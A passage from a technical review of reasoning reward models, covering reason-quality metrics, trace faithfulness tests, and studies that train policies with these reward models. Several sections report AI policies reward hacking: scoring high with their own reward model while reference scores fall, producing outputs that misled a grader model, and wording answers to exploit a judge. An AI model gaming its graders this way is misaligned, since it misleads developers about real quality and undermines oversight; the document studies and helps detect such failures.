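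RRM-32B and Qwen3 14B differed in spurious correctness as much as the policies did. RRM-32B's rates on the three benchmarks were 59.0%, 36.7% and 62.4%, against 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9% for Qwen3 14B. This is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning caused the difference, because the two models also differ in size and training.

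In the next, better-controlled experiment, the team trained the same policy with each of the six reward models from its earlier table. The first column below is the paper's average over eight tests. The second averages the five tests with checkable answers (two maths competitions, graduate-level science, coding and following precise instructions), and the third averages the three general conversation tests, which are graded by language models.

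| Reward model | All eight | Checkable answers | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, untrained | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, verdict-only | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, untrained | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, verdict-only | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

R-Align beat verdict-only training by 2.1 and 2.3 points overall, and did better on both kinds of test. But no policy improved on the tests with checkable answers, and at 8 billion parameters, scores on those tests fell least with the untrained reward model. The policy trained with the smaller R-Align model fell from 32.0 to 26.9 on following precise instructions, the lowest score of any policy. Better reasons seem to have reduced but not eliminated the losses from this kind of training. The gains in conversation may partly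 reflect language models' preferences, since R-Align teaches its reward models to give Gemini's reasons and other language models grade the results.

Lai and colleagues also report that the fidelity score predicts policy quality far better than accuracy does, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.37 on HelpSteer3. These figures depend heavily on RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but produced a failed policy. For the six reward models in the table, the correlations are about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, and six models are too few to show that this difference is real. Fidelity does explain the RRM-32B failure, which accuracy does not, but that is one case.

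The other groups also report that training with their own rewards produced better policies, but when Li and colleagues retested the two earlier methods, they found no clear advantage over verdict-only training.

### Problems with reference reasons

*R-Align* used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations and to check other models' traces against them. Gemini also scored best, with spurious correctness of 1.6% to 5.6%. It may well reason better than the others, but its traces are also likely to match explanations it wrote itself. On PPE Preference it had the lowest rate of all, 1.6%, but its accuracy was only 62.7%, below most of the models it outranked. The results for R-Align itself have the same problem, because its training data also contained Gemini's explanations. Part of the fall in spurious correctness must come from learning to emphasise the same points as those explanations.

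In the paper's human check, annotators looked at 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3 14B and decided whether each trace matched the reference. Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90. This shows that Gemini can compare two explanations, but it is little evidence that the reference was right, because the annotators used Gemini's reference too. For label-only data, the reference is a justification written after the fact, and several justifications may be equally good for the same comparison. Lai and colleagues reply that the strongest models mostly converge on the reference reason, which is some evidence that it is not arbitrary.

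Rationale consistency avoids some of this by using reasons from human experts. Replacing the Qwen3 matcher with DeepSeek-R1 barely changed the scores ($R^2=0.98$), and the ranking of models was similar on the creative-writing comparisons. The metric's more serious weakness is that it measures only how many of the experts' reasons the judge gives. A judge that gives three of those reasons and adds a false one scores the same as a judge that gives only the three.

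In a small test with 49 labelled critiques, Wang and colleagues found that language models judged critiques less accurately without a human reference. When asked directly whether a critique was sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead compared the critique's main arguments with a human's, accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. *C2-Faith* (2026) also reports that language-model judges overestimate how complete a piece of reasoning is.

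Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, break the task into smaller checks that need no reference. They split the trace into separate claims and score whether each claim is true of the answers, whether the claims cover the important differences, and whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. The last score uses fixed weights for criteria such as correctness and clarity. If every criterion is simply won, tied or lost, their formula reduces to

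$$S=W_{\text{for}}+\tfrac12 W_{\text{tie}}$$

where $W_{\text{for}}$ is the total weight of criteria that the trace shows the chosen answer winning, and $W_{\text{tie}}$ is the weight of those it shows to be tied. Criteria that the trace doesn't address add nothing. With the paper's weights for general requests, a Tips trace that establishes only B's clearer layout scores 0.15. One that also establishes that B follows instructions better scores 0.45. Above 0.5, the verdict holds whatever the remaining criteria would show.

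Sun and colleagues used these scores to train judges, which did better than judges trained on verdicts alone. For Qwen3 8B, the gain on RM-Bench was 2.7 points. The researchers also tested the smaller R-Align model, which scored 72.8% on RM-Bench, slightly below their verdict-only Qwen3 8B at 73.5%. The two models were trained on different data, but the comparison gives no evidence that R-Align's better reasons made its verdicts more accurate.

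The Qwen team calls reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well in training so it can pursue different goals later. The paper's experiments don't test for that. o3-mini gave weak reasons for choosing B, but there is no evidence that it was hiding better ones or trying to mislead anyone.

### Whether the trace causes the verdict

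All of these measures evaluate the text of the trace, but none shows that the text determined the verdict. o3-mini may have chosen B for its emojis and labels, in which case its trace accurately reported a poor reason. A judge trained to match expert reasons could also choose B for its layout and then write about the missing name. It would receive the same reward for matching reasons as a judge that checked the name before choosing.

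One way to test the written reasoning is to edit an answer and see whether the reasoning changes accordingly. Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important point no longer held, which for the Tips ads could mean adding the product's name to answer A. Their training raised the share of traces in which the judge updated the relevant assessment from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama model and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen model. The traces therefore respond to what the answers contain, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the traces reflect how the model decides.

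*Faithful or Fabricated?* describes the reverse test, which keeps the texts the same and changes an irrelevant cue. Judges compared pairs of summaries with no label, a correct label for the kind of system that wrote each one, a false label, or a meaningless badge. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the cues. Judges were more stable when they had to write notes with quotations first, then score the summaries from those notes, which they could not revise.

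The most direct test cuts the trace short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, stop the model after $k$ tokens of its trace, make it answer, and measure how far it is from its final answer:

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after $k$ tokens, $T$ is the length of the trace, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures the difference between two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. If a judge gives B a probability of 95% before it writes anything and that probability never changes, the score is 0, even if the trace looks good.

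Yu and colleagues applied this to puzzles and other reasoning tasks, not to reward models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rewarding only correct answers. The score fell on 19 of 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On tasks where the trace ended up both unimportant and uninformative, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Pairwise judging may be at least as prone to this problem, since a judge can often guess the label before reasoning.

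On eight tasks where the score had been close to zero, fine-tuning on 64 traces from o3-mini before reinforcement learning raised the final score to about 0.4, compared with 0.05 after reinforcement learning alone. Adding the score to the reward also raised it, with similar accuracy and without the traces. If the same holds for judges, fine-tuning first could make the verdict depend more on the trace, even where fine-tuning adds little accuracy. The scores would not carry over directly, because a judge that starts undecided between two answers can move only from a probability of 0.5 to 1, which limits its score to about a third of the maximum.

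## Using the trained reward model to train another model

A reward model's static accuracy does not reliably predict how good a policy it will train, although developers care about accuracy mainly as a possible predictor of this. During training, the policy's answers become less like those in the labelled comparisons, and the policy writes more of whatever the reward model overrates. Two studies from 2026 trained policies with both reasoning and answer-only reward models, and their results conflict on which kind works better.

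### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs one number for each answer in a group. A pointwise reward model provides it directly, but whole-number scores often tie, and a group of tied answers teaches the policy nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore used the expected score,

$$r(y)=\sum_{s=0}^{9}s\,p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the score $s$, rescaled so that the ten probabilities sum to 1. Suppose one answer gets a 7 with probability 0.6, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 6 with probability 0.1. Its expected score is 7.2. If the probabilities of 6 and 8 are the other way round for a second answer, its expected score is 6.8. The most likely score is 7 for both, so taking only that score would have produced a tie. The benefit is probably smaller for a reasoning reward model, because its trace has usually settled on one score before the model outputs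 it.

A pairwise reward model can compare the policy's answers with one another. Each answer's reward is then its average win rate against the rest of the group:

$$r(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1(y_i\text{ beats }y_j)$$

In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71. If each pair gets one verdict, the average reward in a group is always one half, however good the answers are, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. (Liu, Yu and colleagues give the average as zero, which is true only after GRPO subtracts the mean.) To track progress, they compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

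Comparing every pair of answers takes many more calls to the reward model than scoring each answer separately. Eight answers need 8 pointwise calls, but they form 28 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls. Two other schemes need fewer calls. One compares each answer with a single fixed answer, and the other arranges the answers in a circle and compares only neighbours.

| Scheme | Calls for 8 answers | Calls for 16 answers |
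|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each answer with one fixed answer | 8 | 16 |
| Compare neighbours in a circle | 8 | 16 |
| Compare every pair, one order | 28 | 120 |
| Compare every pair, both orders | 56 | 240 |

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise reward model took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

### Pairwise training with Think-RM

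Hong and colleagues used Think-RM's verdicts without first turning them into a score for each answer. For every pair of answers to a prompt, they record a difference $d_{ij}$, which is positive if answer $i$ wins and negative if it loses. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_{j}d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{2(G-1)}\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

If every $d_{ij}$ were an exact difference between two rewards, this would equal the ordinary GRPO advantage. The six-step version of Think-RM sets the size of $d_{ij}$ to the predicted strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The binary version doesn't predict strength, so it uses 1 divided by the length of the trace. A verdict that took 500 tokens therefore counts four times as much as one that took 2,000. This assumes that the reward model writes longer traces when the choice is close.

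The formula also gives less weight to verdicts that contradict one another. With four answers and traces of equal length, verdicts that form a consistent ranking give advantages of +1.06, +0.35, −0.35 and −1.06. If the verdicts form a cycle, so that two answers win two comparisons each and the other two win one each, the advantages are +0.35 and −0.35. Ordinary GRPO applied to win rates would give +0.87 and −0.87 for the cycle, because it rescales even small differences to a standard size.

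Hong and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,000 prompts, with four answers per prompt. They evaluated the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with another model's. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the grader's preference for longer answers.

| Reward model | Policy training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
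|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.5% | 31.1% | 2,296 |
| Bradley-Terry | Pointwise | 27.5% | 33.1% | 2,300 |
| Short traces, trained on human justifications | Pairwise | 31.9% | 40.3% | 2,430 |
| Short traces, trained on QwQ-32B's explanations | Pairwise | 31.7% | 41.1% | 2,408 |
| Think-RM, binary | Pairwise | 31.6% | 47.2% | 2,838 |
| Think-RM, six-step | Pairwise | 31.9% | 42.7% | 2,574 |

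All four generative reward models produced better policies than the Bradley-Terry model, by about four points after the length correction. But the training method and the reward model changed together, so either could be responsible. A run that reduced the Bradley-Terry model's scores to wins and losses would have helped separate their effects, but Hong and colleagues don't report one.

Long reasoning made no difference to the length-controlled win rates. Policies trained with the short-trace models, which voted over four traces, did as well as those trained with Think-RM, although Think-RM had beaten the short-trace models by about seven points on RM-Bench. The policy trained with binary Think-RM had the highest raw win rate, but its answers were also 24% longer than the original model's. Hong and colleagues note that the two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate (64.4% and 65.0%)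 on held-out comparisons from the dataset that supplied the prompts, and suggest that its prompts are relatively easy. Accuracy that low seems more likely to reflect noisy labels. Either way, an advantage in judging maths helps little when the policy is trained on ordinary conversation.

### Policies trained to satisfy gpt-oss-120b

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their reward models to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train policies from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. Because the reward models were meant to match gpt-oss-120b, a policy was reward hacking if its own reward model's scores rose while those from gpt-oss-120b fell.

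Every policy trained with an answer-only reward model ended up this way. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own reward model while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger reward models, up to 14 billion parameters, allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Neither did a penalty for drifting from the original policy, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

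Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter two-stage reasoning reward models received increasingly high scores from gpt-oss-120b, with slow gains for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and fast gains after that. However, the Llama policy reached its high scores through outputs that misled gpt-oss-120b rather than through better answers.

| Reward model | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
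|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.82 | Peak, then fall |
| 14B, answer-only, with criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.72 | Peak, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, RL-only | 85.10 | Reward hacking, as with answer-only models |
| 8B, reasoning, RL-only | 85.99 | Reward hacking, as with answer-only models |
| 4B, reasoning, both stages | 85.94 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, both stages | 89.34 | Keep rising |

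Static agreement with gpt-oss-120b would have been a poor way to choose among these reward models. The 14-billion-parameter answer-only model agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4-billion-parameter two-stage model did, but the policies trained with it were worse, as judged by gpt-oss-120b. Adding criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt raised the answer-only model's agreement above that of every reasoning model in the table, but policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking.

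Training a reasoning reward model in both stages did not guarantee good policies. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning reward model led to milder reward hacking than an answer-only model of the same size, but the policies still got worse. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on gpt-oss-120b's shortest traces led to severe reward hacking. Medium-length traces gave better policies, though the longest traces gave the best ones on average. In a pairwise version of the experiment, as in the pointwise one, policies trained with the answer-only reward model hacked the reward, while those trained with the reasoning reward model received high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

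These results are good evidence against relying on answer-only reward models for long runs in this setup. They are weaker evidence for the two-stage models, because a policy that misleads gpt-oss-120b has not become more useful, however high its score. The two-stage models evidently stayed close to gpt-oss-120b's judgments even on answers unlike those they had trained on, but they seem to have copied its weaknesses too, which matters to a developer whose real standard is human opinion.

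### Policies trained to write stories

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in creative writing. They trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes two stories for each prompt.
2. The reward model compares them in both orders.
3. The training program combines the two verdicts and drops the pair if they cancel out.
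4. A DPO update makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other one.

Dropping contradictory pairs means that position bias mostly costs data and adds few wrong labels.

The reference evaluator was the 32-billion-parameter answer-only model that had labelled the reward models' training data. It compared stories from different points in training, and the team converted its choices into Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

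The reasoning reward models had higher static accuracy than the answer-only models at every size. However, policies trained with the answer-only models reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy | Reward model | Peak rating, answer-only minus reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
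| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the recorded comparisons. Each setting had one training run of each kind, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The team re-rated the runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy and reward model in a separate comparison that included untrained reward models. The answer-only run peaked at 961 and the reasoning run at 803, which means the answer-only policy would be expected to win about 71% of comparisons between the two at their peaks. The reasoning run then fell to 501 by step 460, low enough that its peak version would be expected to win about 85% of comparisons against its final one, as judged by the reference evaluator. Over the 140 steps between that peak and step 460, the policy's rating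 from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972. This rise during a fall in the reference rating is reward hacking, as measured by this reference.

At step 460, a policy that used the untrained reasoning model as its reward model was rated 542, slightly above the policy whose reward model was trained with reinforcement learning. But single ratings are noisy. Ten steps earlier, the policy with the untrained reward model was well behind, at 414 to 577.

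Policies trained with reasoning reward models lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run across the eight settings, compared with 60 points for policies trained with answer-only models. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model, the 8-billion-parameter policy also peaked sooner than the 4-billion-parameter one, at around step 130 rather than step 320. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a reward model's weaknesses earlier, but they did not test this.

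Training the reward model for longer did not always produce a better policy. In one experiment, the team trained policies with different checkpoints of the same reasoning reward model. The checkpoint from step 250 produced a better policy than the one from step 300, even though the later checkpoint had higher static accuracy (82.3% versus 79.2%).

Using a larger reward model helped more consistently. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only reward model to 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Among the reasoning models, however, the 8-billion-parameter one scored 1,488, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one at 1,437.

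### How far to trust the answer-only result

Raychev and colleagues caution that their experiment compares two complete training recipes and does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the answer-only reward models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning models with GRPO. They also note that the reference evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model. The answer-only reward models may therefore have inherited more of its preferences, including some that readers would not share.

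A follow-up with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, was inconclusive. It compared stories from the peak versions of the 4-billion-parameter policies trained in the two kinds of run, and preferred the answer-only run's story in 42 of 80 cases. The answer-only run won 17 of 40 comparisons when the reward models had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion, well short of the roughly 27 and 33 wins predicted from the Elo gaps in the table. The reference evaluator therefore probably exaggerates the answer-only models' advantage, though some advantage may be real.

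The stories also give reason to doubt that the policy became a better writer. At the peak of the answer-only run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and reward model, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The reference evaluator can't detect this repetition across stories because it compares only two at a time.

### Where the two studies differ

| | Liu, Yu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
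|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Reasoning reward models | Trained on teacher traces and then by reinforcement learning, or RL-only | RL-only |
| Reference evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | Qwen3 32B, answer-only, trained on Reddit votes |
| Verdicts | Mostly scores for single answers | Choices between two answers |
| Policy algorithm | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
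| Better policies, according to the reference | Two-stage reasoning reward models | Answer-only reward models |

The studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest, because Raychev and colleagues did not train policies with a reasoning reward model trained on a teacher's traces. Both studies did use reasoning reward models trained without such traces, and in both, the policies' scores rose with these reward models but fell with the reference evaluator.

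One possible reason, which Raychev and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that a reward model trained only on verdicts can learn reasoning that works on its training comparisons but fails on the unfamiliar answers that a policy produces later. This fits the finding by Lai and colleagues that rewarding sound reasons led to better policies than rewarding the verdict alone. But teacher traces might help for a less encouraging reason. In the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the teacher was also the reference evaluator, so its traces taught the reward model that particular evaluator's way of reasoning. Using a teacher unrelated to the reference evaluator would help to tell these explanations apart, but neither study did this.

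The two studies disagree about answer-only reward models, which led to severe reward hacking in one and only modest declines in the other. Pairwise verdicts can't fully explain the difference, because Liu, Yu and colleagues also saw reward hacking with a pairwise answer-only model. The task, the policy algorithm, the length of training and the reference evaluator could also contribute. The reference evaluator seems especially important, because the winning reward models in each study judged the same way it did, either reasoning first or answering directly. This is an inference from only two cases, but it is a good reason not to treat either study's ranking as general.

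Both studies also found little benefit from keeping the policy close to its starting point. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of this constraint in online DPO with an answer-only reward model. The weakest setting received the highest rating from the reference evaluator, a peak of 1,122, compared with about 378 for the strongest. Those runs lasted only 260 steps, so longer runs might still need a stronger constraint.

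### Use in large training runs

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano using a reasoning reward model that had itself been trained with RL alone, which suggests that skipping the warm-up need not lead to failure. But that reward model started as a 235-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well, so it differs greatly from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models in the two studies.

The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model arranges them in a circle and compares each answer with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer comes first in one comparison and second in the other, so some position bias evens out. As in its own training, the reward model scores both answers and ranks the pair from 1 to 6. The ranking matters only when the scores tie. If both answers get a 4 and the ranking is 3, slightly in favour of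 the first, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. An answer's reward is the average of its two scores, not its win rate, so a good answer loses little when it is compared with two excellent ones.

With this reward alone, the policy's outputs grew quickly. NVIDIA distinguishes this from reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the policy's own reasoning, which the reward model does not see. To limit it, the company adds a correction based on length $\ell$ within each group:

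$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},\qquad R_i=R_i^{\text{base}}+\lambda\,(w_i-\bar w)$$

Here $\bar w$ is the group's average. NVIDIA applies the correction separately to the policy's reasoning and its final answer, with $\lambda=0.5$ for both. If four answers have 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the corrections are +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. The shortest answer also earns an extra 0.5 if its quality is in the top fifth of the group, and the same applies to the shortest reasoning. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

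One weakness of the formula is that it always separates the shortest and longest answers by 0.5, even if their lengths differ by only ten tokens. When all the answers are about equally long and equally good, trivial differences in length can determine which ones the policy learns from.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the same base with the same kind of reward model and the same length corrections. They compared all 120 pairs to get a cleaner signal and stopped training after about 30 steps. They used a drift penalty of 0.03 to protect the policy's other abilities rather than to prevent reward hacking.

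In a separate, longer run, the score on the hard prompts of the benchmark ArenaHard v2 rose from 71.5 to 81.7 after 100 steps, then fell to 80.7 after 160. The creative-writing score rose from 40.6 to 68.6 and then to 71.2 at the same steps. Language models grade this benchmark, and the Llama policy that misled gpt-oss-120b scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part. Nothing suggests that the Nemotron models also mislead their graders, but a high creative-writing score does not rule it out.

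Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a third way to use pairwise verdicts. With only one call per answer, the reward model compares the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model and rates it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better. For a given prompt, the policy's answer always appears in the same position, so any position bias shifts the scores of the whole group of answers in the same direction. GRPO removes most of this shift when it subtracts the group's average score.

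The choice of fixed answer determines how hard it is for the policy to win. Weak answers were too easy to beat from the start, and answers from mid-sized models had become too easy by the end of training.

Reflection tried two alternatives and found both worse. Pointwise scores within each group spanned only about a quarter of the reward range. GRPO's rescaling would undo a uniform compression, so the harm presumably came from ties or from noise that was large compared with the remaining differences. Rewards based on the model's preference probabilities had the opposite problem, giving almost the maximum reward to answers that were barely better or no better.

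The policy also learned to exploit its graders. In a separate part of Beam's training, a judge gave different rewards for confident and hedged answers to factual questions, and the policy learned to word its answers to take advantage of this. Reflection switched to a stricter judge and a simpler reward with three outcomes (correct, declined or wrong). For open-ended conversation, it added one grader that penalised padding, such as unnecessary follow-up questions, and another that penalised withholding an answer. It weighted each penalty by how often the grader's flags matched human labels. Reflection's ratings of the policy improved after it corrected such problems, and after an earlier change to stronger judges and stronger fixed answers.

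### Checks during policy training

The most useful check is a second evaluator that isn't used to compute the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the second evaluator's scores fall, the developer should go back to an earlier version of the policy. In the 4-billion-parameter run by Raychev and colleagues, this would have meant stopping near step 320 instead of continuing to 460. Developers should use different prompts to choose a version than to report its quality, since the highest of 47 noisy ratings usually overstates the policy's quality.

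The second evaluator should come from a different model family than the reward model and, if possible, differ in whether it reasons before judging. Another language model is not enough by itself, because GPT-4.1 also gave high marks to the misleading Llama policy. Tests with checkable answers cover a different kind of failure. The policies Lai and colleagues trained improved in conversation but not on such tests, and some did worse on them.

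People should also read the policy's answers throughout the run. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered what the Llama policy was doing by reading its outputs, after every automatic score had looked excellent. Every two weeks, Reflection collects new human ratings on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of answers, and uses them to recalibrate its automatic judges. The ratings also showed that as the model improved, the overall rating came to depend less on whether an answer covered everything in the request and more on whether it stayed focused. A reward model trained only on the early ratings would have kept rewarding coverage.

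Those new labels can also be used to measure the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's answers, which matters more at that point than its accuracy on the original comparisons. If accuracy on the current policy's answers has fallen, the reward model needs new training data before the run continues.

Several other signs are easy to track. Average length should be logged separately for the policy's reasoning and its final answers, since only the answers directly affect the scores from most reward models. A count of repeated opening lines would have revealed the uniform stories immediately. With pointwise rewards, the share of answers that score close to the maximum is also worth tracking. Once nearly all of them do, GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain, which are more likely to come from noise or a flaw in the reward model than from a real difference in quality.

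## Choosing how much reasoning to pay for

A developer can use extra compute on a judgment by letting the reward model write a longer trace or by taking a vote over several short ones. The developer can also save long reasoning for hard cases, or have a scalar head read the trace and produce the score. The evidence is strongest for a single trace long enough to work the problem out, mainly on maths and similar tasks. The extra length improves accuracy much less on everyday requests.

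### Longer traces

Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled reward model with output limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They tested each version at its training limit and kept the data and other settings the same. Average accuracy across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose with the limit. This may overstate the value of length, because the starting model already tended to reason at length. With a limit of 512 tokens, many of its early traces would have been cut off before reaching a verdict, and a missing verdict counts as wrong. A model trained on short demonstrations might lose less accuracy at short limits.

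Liu, Yu and colleagues varied the demonstrations instead, training 8-billion-parameter judges on gpt-oss-120b's traces at three levels of effort.

| Effort | Average trace | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 | Severe reward hacking |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 | Better, especially when starting from Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 | Best on average |

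Each step up made the traces nearly five times as long. The first step cut disagreement by 30%, and the second cut the remainder by 24%. But the gain in agreement per extra 100 tokens fell from 3.9 points to 0.4.

The policies' results are a reason to use more than 200 tokens of reasoning, though 200 might be reasonable based on agreement alone. Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high scores from that judge sooner than those trained with the medium-effort one did from theirs, but gpt-oss-120b rated them worse. However, gpt-oss-120b's ratings also determined which policies counted as best, and one policy trained with a high-effort judge had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b. The judges' training data also differed. The team kept a lower-effort trace only if its verdict matched the high-effort one, so the low-effort judge was trained on fewer cases that need long reasoning.

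Some of the reasoning in long traces is unnecessary, as Think-RM's shorter traces after reinforcement learning showed. A developer can therefore start with long demonstrations and let reinforcement learning shorten the model's reasoning.

### Voting over short traces

Hong and colleagues compared Think-RM with their two short-trace reward models, each used once and then with a majority vote over 16 traces.

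| Reward model | Tokens per judgment on RM-Bench | RM-Bench | RewardBench | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human justifications, one trace | 102 | 67.8% | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| The same, 16 votes | 1,535 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 72.2% |
| Trained on QwQ-32B's explanations, one trace | 401 | 67.5% | 78.3% | 72.0% |
| The same, 16 votes | 6,341 | 68.6% | 79.3% | 72.2% |
| Think-RM, one trace | 1,799 | 75.1% | 86.4% | 73.3% |

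On RM-Bench, voting over 16 short QwQ-style explanations used 3.5 times as many tokens as one Think-RM trace and scored 6.5 points lower overall and 11.8 points lower in maths. Reinforcement learning, which only Think-RM received, does not explain the gap, because Think-RM scored 75.2% on RM-Bench before that stage. On HelpSteer3, where the labels record annotators' preferences, Think-RM led by only about a point.

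Voting helps when a model's errors vary from one trace to the next. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a single trace gives the right verdict on comparison $c$. As the number of votes $N$ grows, the majority is almost always right where $p_c$ is above one half and almost always wrong where it is below:

$$\text{accuracy}(N)\;\longrightarrow\;\Pr\big(p_c>\tfrac12\big)$$

Voting over several traces helps little when a judge makes the same errors on nearly every trace. If a judge is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of comparisons and 30% of the time on the rest, one trace is right 60% of the time overall, and a vote over 15 traces is right 72.5% of the time. If it is instead right 98% of the time on two-thirds of comparisons and 2% of the time on the rest, one trace is right 66% of the time, and voting cannot raise that above 67%. The short-trace models compared with Think-RM gained a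 point or less from 16 votes on RM-Bench, so they probably repeated most of their errors on nearly every trace.

One of Think-RM's traces shows how such an error arises. The trace compares two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish and at first favors B because A is incomplete. It then compares the ingredients: A uses kecap manis, the sweet soy sauce normally used in the dish, while B lists only soy sauce. A short judgment that ended after checking completeness would choose B, and sampling 16 such judgments would give the same result.

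Voting can still be useful because the votes can run at the same time, so 16 short traces may finish sooner than one long one if enough GPUs are free. Voting has also helped more in other work, such as the 3.8-point gain that Mahan and colleagues reported on RewardBench. A developer can check whether it would help by sampling several verdicts on each of a few hundred labelled comparisons. If the wrong verdicts are nearly unanimous, more votes won't help.

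### Reasoning at length only when quick judgments disagree

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, use disagreement between quick samples to decide when to reason at length. Their method works as follows:

1. The model gives five quick answers, with different sampling settings.
2. If at least four agree, that answer is final.
3. Otherwise the model writes several long reasoning traces, eight in the reported settings.
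4. A small discriminative model scores the traces, and the answer from the best one is final.

They measured the savings on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 58% of the problems did not need long reasoning.

| Version | Accuracy | Compute (trillion operations) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 s |
| Always reasons at length | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 s |
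| Votes on the long traces instead of scoring them | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 s |
| Always reasons at length, and votes | 69.1% | 23.7 | 3.6 s |

Selective reasoning cut compute and time by about a third each, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points. Xue and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can introduce errors on easy problems. The paper's text gives larger savings, 49% of compute and 62% of time, which do not match its table. The paper reports no token counts. Its appendix describes a different trigger, which checks whether a single first output contains reasoning, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

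These were problems to solve, and the agreement test is much weaker when a judge compares two answers. Five random guesses at an open-ended maths answer will almost never agree, but with only two options, at least four of five random guesses agree 37.5% of the time. A judge with no idea which answer is better would therefore skip long reasoning on more than a third of comparisons, and half of those verdicts would be wrong.

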